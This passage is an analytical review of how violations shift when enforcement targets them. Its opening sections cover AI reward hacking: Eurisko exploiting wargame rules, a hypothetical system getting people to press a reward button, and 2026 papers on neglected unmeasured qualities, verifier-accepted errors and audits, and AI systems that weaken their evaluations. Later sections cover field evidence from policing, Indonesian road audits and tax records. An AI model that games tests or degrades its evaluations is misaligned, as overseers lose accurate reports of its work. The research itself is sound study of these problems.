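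Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame, is an early example. The rules required part of each fleet to stay out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers slowed such swaps from 1982 on, but Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One let a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

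Part of this argument follows from the formula for the best-trained model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the remaining response with the highest reward. But the formula does not include similarity. In a network with shared parameters, similarity can work against displacement, because a near-copy of the forbidden response is the one most likely to lose probability along with it.

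One proposed remedy relies on this kind of spread. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, its designers forbid breaking white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. Instead of banning each colour, the designers could treat the bans as examples and train the robot to infer the general rule behind them. If this worked, it would turn displacement into diffusion. It should be easiest when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole, as "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". But sometimes the loophole is simpler. If people deliver the reward by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the examples may be to get them to press it.

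### Neglect of unmeasured qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the teacher with one measurable task to AI training. Their theory has five axioms:

1. The quality of a response has several dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The AI system's effort responds to the evaluation.
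4. Total effort is finite.
5. The number of dimensions grows faster than the number of tools the system can use, because pairs of tools interact.

Let $w_i$ be the value of quality $i$ to the developer and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. The system divides a fixed amount of effort as if it gave each quality the weight

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward covers it}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

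The "alignment gap" $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the system follows the reward instead of the developer's aims. Wang and Huang define a distortion index $D_i = \tilde w_i/w_i$. Every unmeasured quality has the lowest index, $1-\lambda$. From the first four axioms and this rule, they prove by contradiction that unmeasured qualities get less effort than the developer would choose. No quality has a lower index than an unmeasured one, so if an unmeasured quality got more than the ideal effort, every other quality would too, and the total would exceed the budget.

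Suppose that a program should be correct, readable and honestly documented, that these three qualities matter equally, and that the level of each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5 and every reward weight equal the true value. If the reward covers only correctness, 67 percent of the effort goes to correctness and 17 percent to each of the other two. If the developer adds a check on readability, correctness and readability each get 44 percent and documentation gets 11 percent. Documentation loses a third of its effort although its reward has not changed.

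That loss depends on the assumption of fixed effort. If the system could add effort at a constant penalty per unit, the effort on each quality would depend only on that quality's weight. Documentation would still get too little effort, but checking readability would not reduce that effort. The case for displacement is therefore weaker than the case for neglect. Limits on response length do give language models a budget, but not all qualities compete for it. For example, a true closing report need not be longer than a false one. Wang and Huang also concede that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one, as when more reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence.

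Their **"as if" assumption** is also open to question. Wang and Huang claim only that a language model's behaviour fits a description in which it divides up effort, not that it literally does so. They propose to test this with a standard method from economics, which checks whether choices under different budgets and prices are consistent with a single objective, but they did not run the test. It is also unclear whether their way of estimating $\lambda$ would work. They would compare behaviour with and without evaluation, but if training had made a shortcut habitual, the model would take it in both settings. The comparison would then suggest almost no gap, even though the reward had produced the habit.

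Wang and Huang present the distortion index as a way to predict hacking before deployment, but two of their predictions need extra conditions. A higher index means more effort only if the qualities are equally valuable to the developer. Contrary to what they state, a quality with an index above 1 can get too little effort if another quality has a still higher index and takes up the budget. With the same square-root rule and three equally valuable qualities with indices of 4, 1.5 and 0.5, the middle quality gets 12 percent of the effort, although its ideal share is a third.

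The fifth axiom leads to the prediction that checks will cover a smaller share of qualities as the number of tools grows. If every pair of tools adds one quality, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. If each check covers one quality, a developer who writes five checks per tool would cover at most 91 percent of the qualities with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. But one check can cover many interactions, since a test of the final result may fail if any step goes wrong. Wang and Huang reply that a single score carries only one dimension of information. But the reward in their equations is also a single score, and they count a quality as measured if it affects that score.

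Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would shift from gaming a measure to degrading it. They call the first stage the "Goodhart regime", after the idea that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, and the second the "Campbell regime", after Campbell's law. In the second, the system spends some effort on making its outputs harder to judge. They reason that extra effort on quality brings diminishing returns, so beyond some level of capability, the system gains more by weakening the evaluation. Further gains in capability could then make results worse for the developer. They have only a partial argument for such a threshold.

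### Errors that the verifier accepts

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies pass-or-fail verifiers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), without assuming anything about effort. It divides responses into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$), and assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and $q$ the share of errors among accepted responses. The average reward equals $p$, whatever the value of $q$.

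Moya and colleagues analyse an idealised run in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which points in the direction that increases that probability fastest. The log-odds of an accepted response being an error, $z = \log(q/(1-q))$, then change at the rate

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

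The term with $q$, called "hack bias", is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share. The other term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. If it is negative, it works against errors.

In one simulation, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at $4q$, so the share of errors should initially grow only if $q$ exceeds 0.25. When errors started at 10 percent of accepted responses, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout the run.

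The equation assumes a fixed verifier, but it suggests two effects of adding a check. Rejecting some of the errors lowers $q$ and weakens hack bias, which would help against the remaining errors. It also changes the group of rejected responses, and therefore leakage, which could have the opposite effect.

### What audits add

Developers cannot count accepted errors from the training record alone. Suppose the verifier accepts two groups of responses, A and B, but only one group is correct. If the random choices are the same, training will produce identical responses, rewards and updates whichever group is correct, so a monitor that has only this record cannot identify the wrong group. A correction based on the record also cannot guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses, because a change that reduces errors if A is correct would reduce correct responses if B is correct.

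The same limit applies to a drift penalty. If the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.02, the error rate has changed by at most 10 percentage points, but it could have risen or fallen. The proof doesn't cover monitors with other knowledge of the task, such as a person who reads the code and recognises hardcoded answers.

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. Their correction pushes each update away from the audited errors. Because responses share parameters, this push can also suppress correct responses. Moya and colleagues prevent this by removing the part of the push that would change how fast acceptance grows. For the moment, acceptance then grows as fast as it would without the correction, so any probability the correction removes from errors goes to correct responses. Their main theorem assumes that audits cover all the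 errors the model produces and that the correction is strong enough to overcome the pressure towards errors.

They tested the method on a language model with about half a billion parameters. Each task gave six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair, so the answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten contained an error, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer. The model had first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of training, the averages over five runs on new tasks were as follows:

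| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| No audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Full correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Full correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Simple push away from errors, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

When a quarter of accepted responses were audited, each run with the full correction needed about 72 audits. The simple push eventually did as well, so the audits mattered more than the refinement. But the refinement sped up learning when all accepted responses were audited. After five rounds, correctness was 85 percent with it and 66 percent without it.

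These audits were random and each checked the whole answer, so they left no permanent gap. In simulations with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues instead audited a fixed set of responses, and errors stayed common when the set was small. The language-model experiment also included only one planted easy trick, so it was not designed to show whether suppressing that trick would lead the model to another.

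### When the auditor learns too

So far, the developer has decided how often to audit. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues train a second model as the auditor, and its willingness to audit depends on its own rewards. They build on Becker's theory of deterrence. Let $\Omega$ be what the solver, the model that does the task, gains from misconduct, and let $F$ be the difference in reward between passing an audit and failing one. Misconduct stops paying when the probability of an audit exceeds $\Omega/F$. The auditor earns $C$ for catching misconduct, pays $k$ for each audit and loses $f$ for a false alarm. Neither side has a reason to change when

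$$\text{audit rate} = \frac{\Omega}{F} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{honest share} = \frac{C-k}{C+f}$$

If $\Omega$ is 1 and the penalty $F$ rises from 4 to 10, the audit rate falls from 25 to 10 percent, so the expected penalty returns to its old level and the solver is as dishonest as before. With $C = 1$, $k = 0.1$ and $f = 0.5$, the honest share is 60 percent at either penalty. Doubling the reward for catching dishonesty raises that share to 76 percent. In Becker's model, a larger fine deters because the authority can hold the probability of conviction steady. A developer can likewise make a larger penalty deter dishonesty by fixing the audit rate in advance.

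This balance is also unstable. When the solver behaves well, auditing is no longer worthwhile, so the auditor does less of it and misconduct becomes worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a controller that switched among eight reward schemes according to the results. They tested it with two coding models, a solver that wrote a program or declined to answer and an auditor that could write a test meant to expose a bug. Wrong programs fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent of responses with the controller, but stayed near 60 percent in three comparison runs without it. Each method had only one run.

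On a separate coding benchmark, the solver trained with the controller gave wrong programs on 57 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for a solver trained with a fixed pass-or-fail reward. The controller-trained solver also declined to answer much more often and solved fewer tasks.

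## Field experiments on police patrols and public audits

In the models, displacement can range from negative to more than full, so its actual size has to be measured. Researchers have measured it mostly in trials of hot spots policing, in which officers concentrate on small areas, such as a street corner or a block, where much of a city's crime occurs. If offenders moved to nearby streets, the practice would prevent little crime.

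### How to count crime that moves

A typical trial compares three kinds of area. Police patrol the target areas more heavily. The catchment area around each target, often one or two blocks wide, gets no extra police. Control areas get ordinary policing. In a randomised trial, researchers choose by lottery which hot spots get extra patrols, so they can compare the surroundings of hot spots with and without them.

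Control areas must be far enough from the patrolled areas that displaced crime does not reach them. Suppose two streets have 100 crimes each, and a patrol on the first moves 20 of its crimes to the second. If the second street is the control, the comparison is 80 against 120, and the patrol seems to have prevented 40 crimes when it prevented none. If the patrol instead reduces crime on the control street too, an effect called diffusion of benefits, it looks less effective than it is.

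Displaced crime is also hard to detect when it spreads thinly. Tobón, in *Placed-based interventions, police trust and crime*, gives the example of a hot spot whose eight crimes disappear when the police arrive. If all eight moved to the 100 nearest streets, and each of those streets had one crime before, the total there would rise from 100 to 108. Chance alone commonly shifts a count of 100 by about 10 in either direction, so nobody could tell full displacement from none. With 100 such hot spots, the nearby total would rise from 10,000 to 10,800, while chance would typically shift it by only about 100. Real crime counts vary more than this because crimes cluster.

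Police records also omit crimes that nobody reports, and heavier patrols may change how many people report crimes. Some research teams therefore survey residents or send their own observers.

### A study designed to find displacement

Most early evaluations treated displacement as an afterthought. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that made it the main question. The results had already appeared in the journal *Criminology*, in *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006).

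The researchers studied one area known for prostitution and one known for drug dealing and violence. They dropped a third site, for burglary, because the police did not carry out the plan consistently. They wanted sites where displacement would be visible if it happened, with no physical barriers around them and enough crime on nearby blocks for a fall to be visible, but not so much that a rise would be hard to detect. Offenders also made money from these crimes, so they would feel pressure to continue.

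At the prostitution site, two full-time officers made arrests, female officers posed as prostitutes in seven operations against clients, and the city fenced off a wooded area. At the drug site, the number of officers rose from two to a squad of nine, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. Each site had two catchment areas, one next to the target and one farther out. The officers had maps of the target areas and had to justify any arrest outside them.

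Twelve trained observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to street blocks before, during and after the operations. In the first month, prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70 percent, from three events per visit to one. It also fell in both catchment areas, by 38 to 64 percent depending on the period, after adjustment for citywide trends. Around the drug site, disorder such as public drinking and loud disputes fell by 48 to 62 percent in the target area and by 43 to 64 percent in the catchment areas. Drug activity in the catchment areas fell by 33 to 80 percent, but there had been so little of it that chance could explain the drop.

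Declines this large make much hidden displacement into the same blocks unlikely. But the study had only two sites, which were not chosen at random, and it used citywide emergency calls as the control instead of comparison sites.

The researchers also interviewed 47 people arrested at the prostitution site and 51 arrested at the drug site. Only three prostitutes and six drug arrestees said they had moved their business. Most lived close to where they worked. One woman explained that she kept to areas she knew because she could find help there. Drug sellers feared the dealers who already controlled other streets, and one said of selling away from home, "That's how people get themselves killed."

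These interviews probably understate movement. Everyone interviewed had been arrested in a target area, so offenders who left early and stayed away were not interviewed. An ethnographer who worked in and around the prostitution site filled part of this gap.

Offenders changed their methods more often than their locations. Some prostitutes began to arrange meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting on the street. Several worked very late at night or very early in the morning to avoid patrols. One tried to sell drugs, used them herself, and came into conflict with her supplier. Observers on the street could not see the prearranged meetings, so the 70 percent drop in street prostitution overstates the fall in prostitution as a whole. Weisburd and colleagues think that total activity probably fell too, but they did not measure it.

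### Reviews of many trials

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies, 27 of them randomised, which contained 78 tests of hot spots policing. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. Researchers looked for displacement or diffusion in only 46 of the 78 tests, and the average result in those suggested diffusion.

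The average covers a wide range of results. A few cases from the review show how much they differ:

| City and type of policing | Effect in the target areas | Effect nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, guards at Jewish centres after a terrorist attack | Vehicle thefts fell by 75% | No clear change |
| Jacksonville, problem-solving at violent places | Street violence fell by 33% | Displacement |
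| Philadelphia, foot patrols | Violent street crime fell by 23% | Displacement, smaller than the gain |
| Newark, saturation patrols | Violence fell by 30% | Assaults and shootings fell, robberies rose |
| Camden, visible patrols | Violent, drug and vehicle crime and burglary fell | Vehicle crime rose, the other three fell |

In Newark, the crime that moved was robbery, which people commit for money. This fits the economic model, in which a robber still needs cash after a patrol arrives, whereas a fight that the patrol prevents may not happen elsewhere. The Camden results fit less well, because vehicle crime rose nearby but burglary, also committed for money, fell.

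Abt, Wilson and colleagues compared 17 systematic reviews of place-based crime prevention in *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (2024) and concluded that these programmes do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. Two of the reviews focused on displacement. In the first, from 2011, Kate Bowers and her co-authors found 44 studies of policing focused on particular areas, but only 16 had usable figures, and only five of those were randomised. The pooled odds ratio for the target areas was 1.39. If crime stayed constant in the control areas, there was 1.39 times as much crime in the target areas before the intervention as after it, a fall of 28 percent. Adjacent areas showed a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

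The second review, by Cody Telep and others in 2014, covered larger areas, such as neighbourhoods and whole cities. This matters because an offender who leaves a patrolled corner may go farther than two blocks. The average odds ratio for spillovers was 1.07, or 1.11 when the reviewers took the most favourable estimate from each study. Neither differed reliably from 1, the value that indicates no change. None of the studies was randomised, so differences between neighbourhoods could have masked a modest amount of displacement.

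The 17 reviews agree partly because they draw on many of the same trials, most of them in American cities. They therefore provide much less evidence than 17 independent tests would.

### Doubled patrols in Bogotá

In 2016 the mayor of Bogotá made hot spots policing a central part of the city's security plan, and researchers persuaded the city to run it as an experiment. Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation that coordinated the work, described it as the largest trial of its kind by an order of magnitude. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) gives the details in a draft of a paper published in a journal in 2021.

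The researchers and the police picked 1,919 street segments with crime problems, where a segment is the stretch of street between two intersections. They randomly assigned 756 of them to extra patrols for eight months, which added 77 minutes a day to the usual 92 on each segment. They also randomly assigned 201 segments to better municipal services, such as lighting and rubbish collection, and 75 segments got both. The city hired no new officers, but each patrol team covered about 130 segments and nearly doubled its time on only two, so the others lost very little patrol time. The researchers confirmed this with GPS positions that the police recorded every 30 seconds. Without that check, they could not have ruled out thinner patrols as the cause of a rise in crime elsewhere.

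To detect spillovers, Blattman and colleagues grouped the other streets by whether they were within 250 metres of a treated street, 250 to 500 metres away, or farther. Nearly 78,000 streets outside the experiment lay within 250 metres. Neighbouring streets tend to fall into the same distance group regardless of the lottery's outcome, so standard formulas, which treat each street as independent, make the results look too precise. The researchers therefore reran the lottery many times on a computer and counted how often chance alone produced differences as large as the real ones. They also surveyed about 24,000 residents and found no sign that the patrols had changed how people reported crime.

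The two programmes together prevented an estimated 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, a reduction small enough to be chance. When the researchers included spillovers, they estimated that the programmes had increased crime across the city by about 800 crimes, or 2 percent. That implies about 900 extra crimes on nearby streets, or roughly one for every 86 streets over eight months, which is too small a change to detect in a study of a few blocks.

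Taken literally, these figures give a displacement ratio of 9. Offenders who leave a lucrative street may need to commit more crimes to earn the same money, but they are unlikely to need nine times as many. Much of the estimated rise must therefore be noise or have another cause, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the total includes zero. The trial gives firmer evidence against a large benefit, because it appears to rule out a citywide fall in crime of more than 2 to 3 percent.

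Citywide, the estimates show 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change is statistically significant, but the difference between them is. The researchers suggest that a thief with a lasting need for money goes elsewhere, while someone who would have attacked another person in anger calms down. As other examples of crimes with persistent motives, they cite drug trafficking in Mexico, which moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and drunk driving in an Indian experiment, where drivers took routes around the checkpoints.

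The trial also tested whether more enforcement works better. On the 75 streets with both programmes, reported crime fell by 57 percent. But these streets happened to start with more crime than the others, and the result did not hold under other estimation methods.

### Could the earlier trials have seen displacement?

Blattman and colleagues argue that the agreement among criminologists is based on weak tests. The median hot spots study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Many researchers looked for spillovers only one or two blocks away, and some measured them after the extra patrols had ended. Among the nine studies with more than 15 control places, six reported diffusion and three displacement. Blattman and colleagues think the combined evidence does not rule out large harmful spillovers.

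Andrew Wheeler, who co-wrote two of the studies in Braga's review, called the Bogotá trial excellent but rejected the claim that most other trials had too little statistical power. The number of places is indeed only part of the matter. When Braga and colleagues calculate the uncertainty in a result, they start from the number of crimes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log \mathrm{OR}) = \frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}$$

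Here OR is the odds ratio, $a$ and $b$ are the crime counts in the treated areas before and after, and $c$ and $d$ are the counts in the control areas. A trial with a few high-crime hot spots can therefore give a more precise estimate than one with many low-crime streets.

But the same formula shows that a trial can easily miss displacement. Suppose a trial has 500 crimes in the hot spots and 2,000 in their catchment areas, and patrols cut crime in the hot spots by 16 percent, the average in one recent analysis that Abt and colleagues cite. The hot spots would then have 80 fewer crimes. If all 80 moved into the catchment areas, crime there would rise by 4 percent. With 2,000 crimes in each cell of the formula, the margin of error is about 9 percent either way, so the researchers would report no significant displacement even though the patrols had prevented no crime overall. To detect a change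 of 2 percent, the size of the Bogotá estimate, they would need almost 40,000 crimes in each cell. Clustering of crimes raises the number needed further, and Braga and colleagues enlarge the variance to allow for it.

Pooling dozens of trials narrows the margin of error, and the pooled results lean towards diffusion, which would be hard to explain if displacement were usually complete. Nearly all of this evidence is still compatible with modest displacement spread over wide areas. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP), which promotes research-based policing, includes the Bogotá trial in its catalogue of studies. The entry, CEBCP's *Micro Places*, rates the trial "very rigorous" and lists its effects as mixed.

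### Why crime may stay put

One explanation is that opportunities differ from place to place. Braga and colleagues describe a badly lit corner beside a busy road that brings customers, with an abandoned building where dealers can hide drugs. Few other corners have all of these features. A dealer who leaves gives up most of the income and may decide that the rest is not worth the risk.

Moving also brings difficulties, such as the unfamiliar streets and hostile rivals that offenders in Jersey City wanted to avoid. Unlike poor opportunities, these difficulties can be temporary. A dealer who has established a new pitch does not face them again, so a short trial may miss displacement that a permanent patrol would cause.

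Guerette's first explanation for diffusion, that offenders are uncertain how far enforcement reaches, may also apply to Jersey City. Offenders there did not know where the operation ended, why it was so intense or how long it would last, so they acted on guesses. Weisburd and colleagues suggest that police can exploit this ignorance. If diffusion depends on a mistake, it should fade as offenders discover that police are not watching the next block. Disorder in the catchment areas was still low after the Jersey City operations ended, so any such learning took longer than the study lasted. In Bogotá, the police only lengthened their ordinary patrols, so offenders may have had less reason to imagine a crackdown on the surrounding streets.

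Arrests may explain part of the Jersey City diffusion. Some of the people police arrested in the target areas had probably also committed crimes in nearby blocks, and while in jail they committed crimes in neither place. Removing offenders lowers checked and unchecked violations together, even if nobody chooses to offend less, and an observer who saw only the counts could mistake this for deterrence.

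### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Most police trials measure whether violations move to another place. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment that also shows a possible shift from one kind of violation to another. It covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel under a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Local teams bought the materials and hired the workers, and could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived or for labour that villagers had donated.

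The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of projects. In 283 randomly selected villages, officials learned before construction began that their project would be audited. Auditors would inspect the accounts and the road, then read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Prosecution was rare, but officials could lose face, have to repay the money or lose the next election. The lottery assigned whole subdistricts because officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other, and news of the audits could have frightened officials in the control villages.

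Olken measured theft by comparing what each village claimed to have spent on its road with an estimate of what the road had cost. After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road, measured the layers and estimated how much material it contained. The villages did not know that the engineers were coming. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their pay. Since some sand always blows away or sinks in, Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much loss was normal.

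In the control villages, 27.7 percent of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages where an audit was certain. This drop of 8.5 percentage points is just short of conventional statistical significance, but is significant when drains, retaining walls and similar works are included. Most of Olken's estimates of the drop are close to eight points. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the missing spending.

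The auditors checked how the money was spent but not who got the jobs. In a household survey, Olken asked whether respondents were related to officials and whether anyone in the household had worked on the road for pay, as about 30 percent of households had. Relative to other households, family members of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have such work in audited villages than in control villages. For family members of the project's head, the difference was 14 points.

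Olken sees this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced theft with favours for their families. Officials who expected an inspection may instead have hired relatives because they were more reliable workers. If so, well-connected villagers should also have gained jobs, since social ties discourage shirking, but the audits gave them no significant advantage. Relatives of officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken calls the evidence "by no means definitive". J-PAL's later summary, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, omits this caution and states that village elites shifted to nepotism.

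Olken does not calculate a displacement ratio, but his averages allow a rough upper limit on how much of the gain the favours could have cancelled. About 30 percent of respondents were related to village officials and 6 percent to the project's head. The extra jobs for both groups come to roughly a tenth of all the jobs. Unskilled labour made up about a fifth of road spending, so the wages involved were around 2 percent of spending. Even if all of that money were a loss to the village, it would offset only about a quarter of the eight-point gain. The real loss was probably smaller, because most of the relatives presumably did the work.

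Theft also persisted in what the auditors did examine. Even in villages that knew they would be audited, about a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found some fault in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which do not show whether money was stolen. In all the villages, almost all of the loss came from false quantities, which nobody can verify without digging up the road, rather than from inflated prices, which anyone can compare with those of local suppliers. Officials had apparently chosen the less verifiable form of theft before the experiment began. Comparing audited and unaudited villages cannot reveal this earlier displacement, because both groups had already adapted to the same ordinary checks.

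A second experiment in the same villages tested supervision by residents, who received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no clear effect on missing materials. Workers had a greater personal interest in their own pay than in the amount of gravel. Theft of materials did not rise significantly to offset the drop in missing wages.

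### Violations outside the measurements

A lottery ensures that patrolled and unpatrolled streets, or audited and unaudited villages, differ only by chance at the start. Researchers can attribute later differences to the enforcement, provided that it does not also affect the control group, but only for outcomes that somebody records. If Olken had relied on the engineers alone, the audits would have looked purely beneficial. He found the change in hiring because his survey covered family ties. He did not measure theft from the villages' ordinary budgets, which the extra audits did not cover and which the same officials may have controlled.

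Studies of policing usually look for displacement only on adjacent streets and in the targeted offence, but a few have looked more widely. A study in St. Louis checked whether patrols against gun violence led to more assaults without guns or more violence at hours without patrols, and found neither. In Newark, robberies increased during the hours when the patrols were off duty, while shootings decreased. Street-level crime counts cannot show whether the same people committed the crimes, so an evaluation in Washington followed a group of repeat offenders. It found little sign that they had moved.

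A change of method is harder to look for, because researchers must guess the new method before they can count it. In the Jersey City study, interviewers could ask what had changed, so nobody had to predict that prostitutes would start making appointments. The answers show that this shift occurred, but its size is unknown because nobody had counted appointments before the police arrived.

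## Tax and customs records where only some items can be verified

Researchers in Bogotá and Java had to hire their own surveyors because police and village records left out much of what they needed to count. Tax returns are easier to study because a single form contains both items that the tax authority can verify and items that it cannot, so a shift from one to the other may be visible on the form. Most verification relies on third-party reporting, in which someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer, a bank or a business customer, reports a payment to the authority.

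### Evasion by type of income

The cleanest measurement comes from Denmark, where the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers and deliberately left the other half unaudited (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*). In a working-paper version of the study, estimated evasion was 0.3 percent of income reported by third parties and 37 percent of income reported only by the taxpayer. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income. On these figures, people evaded tax on about 2 percent of income overall, and nearly nine tenths of the evasion was in the 5 percent that nobody else reported.

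The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, finds a similar pattern in its estimates of the "tax gap", the difference between the tax that people and firms owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) put the gap at $696 billion, or 15 percent of all tax owed. For individual income, the losses varied with how much the IRS hears from others:

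| Type of income | Who reports it | Share misreported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and tips | Employer, who also withholds tax | 1% | $9 billion |
| Interest, dividends, pensions and similar | Payer | 6% | $22 billion |
| Sole proprietors' profits, farm income, rents and similar | Mostly the taxpayer alone | 55% | $179 billion |

Income with partial reporting, such as capital gains, accounted for another $71 billion. These are still the newest figures. The IRS has delayed an update due in autumn 2025 (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*), and it had not appeared by mid-November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*).

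Such figures show where evasion occurs, but they do not show that it moved there, as displacement would require. A plumber may hide cash income because nobody reports it, and might hide just as much if employers stopped reporting wages. In the earlier worked example, a penalty would create the same kind of gap between two violations that do not interact ($g = 0$), even though the displacement ratio would be zero. People who want to evade tax may also choose work that pays in cash. That would be displacement if employers' reports drove them to it, but one year's figures cannot show whether that happened.

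The American figures could not show a recent shift in misreporting, because the misreporting rates come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016 and the projections assume that taxpayers have mostly reported their income in the same way since. The IRS (2024) attributed the growth in the tax gap to the economy and to changes in sources of income, not to changes in taxpayers' behaviour, but its method largely assumes that behaviour stayed the same.

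### Ecuador's notices to firms

To see movement, researchers need returns from the same taxpayers before and after a check arrives. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) uses such returns from Ecuador. Firms there list their purchases from each supplier when they file for value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales from which a firm deducts the tax on its purchases. The tax authority can calculate a minimum for a firm's revenue from the purchases its customers report and from card, customs and bank records. It barely used this information before 2011. In 2011 and 2012, it e-mailed almost 8,000 firms that had declared less than the minimum on their corporate income tax returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010, and asked them to file again.

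Those tax years were over, so firms could change only what they reported, not what they had bought or sold. Firms that got no notice almost never amended their old returns, so a notified firm's original return is a good guide to what it would have left on file without the notice.

Depending on the year, only 11 to 19 percent of notified firms filed an amended return within about three months. Some e-mails never reached the right person. Ecuadorian law also allowed prosecution for ignoring a request only if the tax authority had delivered it in person, which it lacked the resources to do. Firms with large discrepancies were about as likely to amend as firms with small ones. The authority had detected violations and told firms about them, but the expected penalty stayed low because detection had few consequences.

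The firms that did respond kept their amendments close to what the authority knew. The notices for 2009 and 2010 stated the authority's own revenue figure, and firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. More than a third of the amending firms matched the figure exactly. The notices for 2008 mentioned a discrepancy but not its size, and firms added only 36 cents per dollar. They seem to have underestimated how much the authority knew.

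In all three years, firms also raised their reported costs, by an average of 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue.

A sample notice illustrates the effect on a tax bill. The firm had declared revenue of $190,500, but the authority had found $255,300. Suppose the firm had also declared costs of $180,500, and now accepts the authority's revenue figure and raises its declared costs at the average rate. Ecuadorian firms had to distribute 15 percent of their profit to employees and pay 25 percent tax on the rest.

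| | Original return | Only revenue corrected | Revenue corrected, costs raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
| Costs | $180,500 | $180,500 | $242,708 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $74,800 | $12,592 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 5.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Tax | $2,125 | $15,895 | $2,676 |

Correcting the revenue alone would have brought the authority another $13,770, but after the added costs are deducted it gets $551. Over the whole programme, the notices raised about $2 million. The firms that amended their returns would have paid around $23 million more if they had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else.

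### Were the added costs false?

The displacement ratio is 0.96 if every added cost was invented, but some may have been real. In 26 percent of all returns for 2009 and 2010, firms declared lower costs than their suppliers and customs records showed. Many of these firms owed no tax and had little reason to list every expense, but costs were also under-reported in 5 percent of returns with tax due. Some firms apparently hide both sales and purchases to look small. When such a firm adds its missing costs, it is correcting its return, so the displacement ratio is lower than 0.96. The firm would also have originally evaded less tax than its hidden revenue suggests.

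Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that firms were mainly fixing honest mistakes. Of the firms that raised their revenue, 38 percent had originally declared no revenue at all, which is hard to do by oversight. If firms had forgotten part of their business, that part should have been about as profitable as the rest, but its profit rate was unrelated to the rate on what they first declared. Firms also favoured costs that are hard to verify, and the line they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs". The researchers conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake. To find out how much was fake, the authority would have had to audit the firms in person, an expense that third-party reporting was supposed to avoid.

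### Why the offset was almost complete

Carrillo and colleagues explain the result by adapting the tax evasion model of Allingham and Sandmo. A firm with true profit $\pi$ chooses what profit $\hat\pi$ and revenue $\hat R$ to report, so as to maximise

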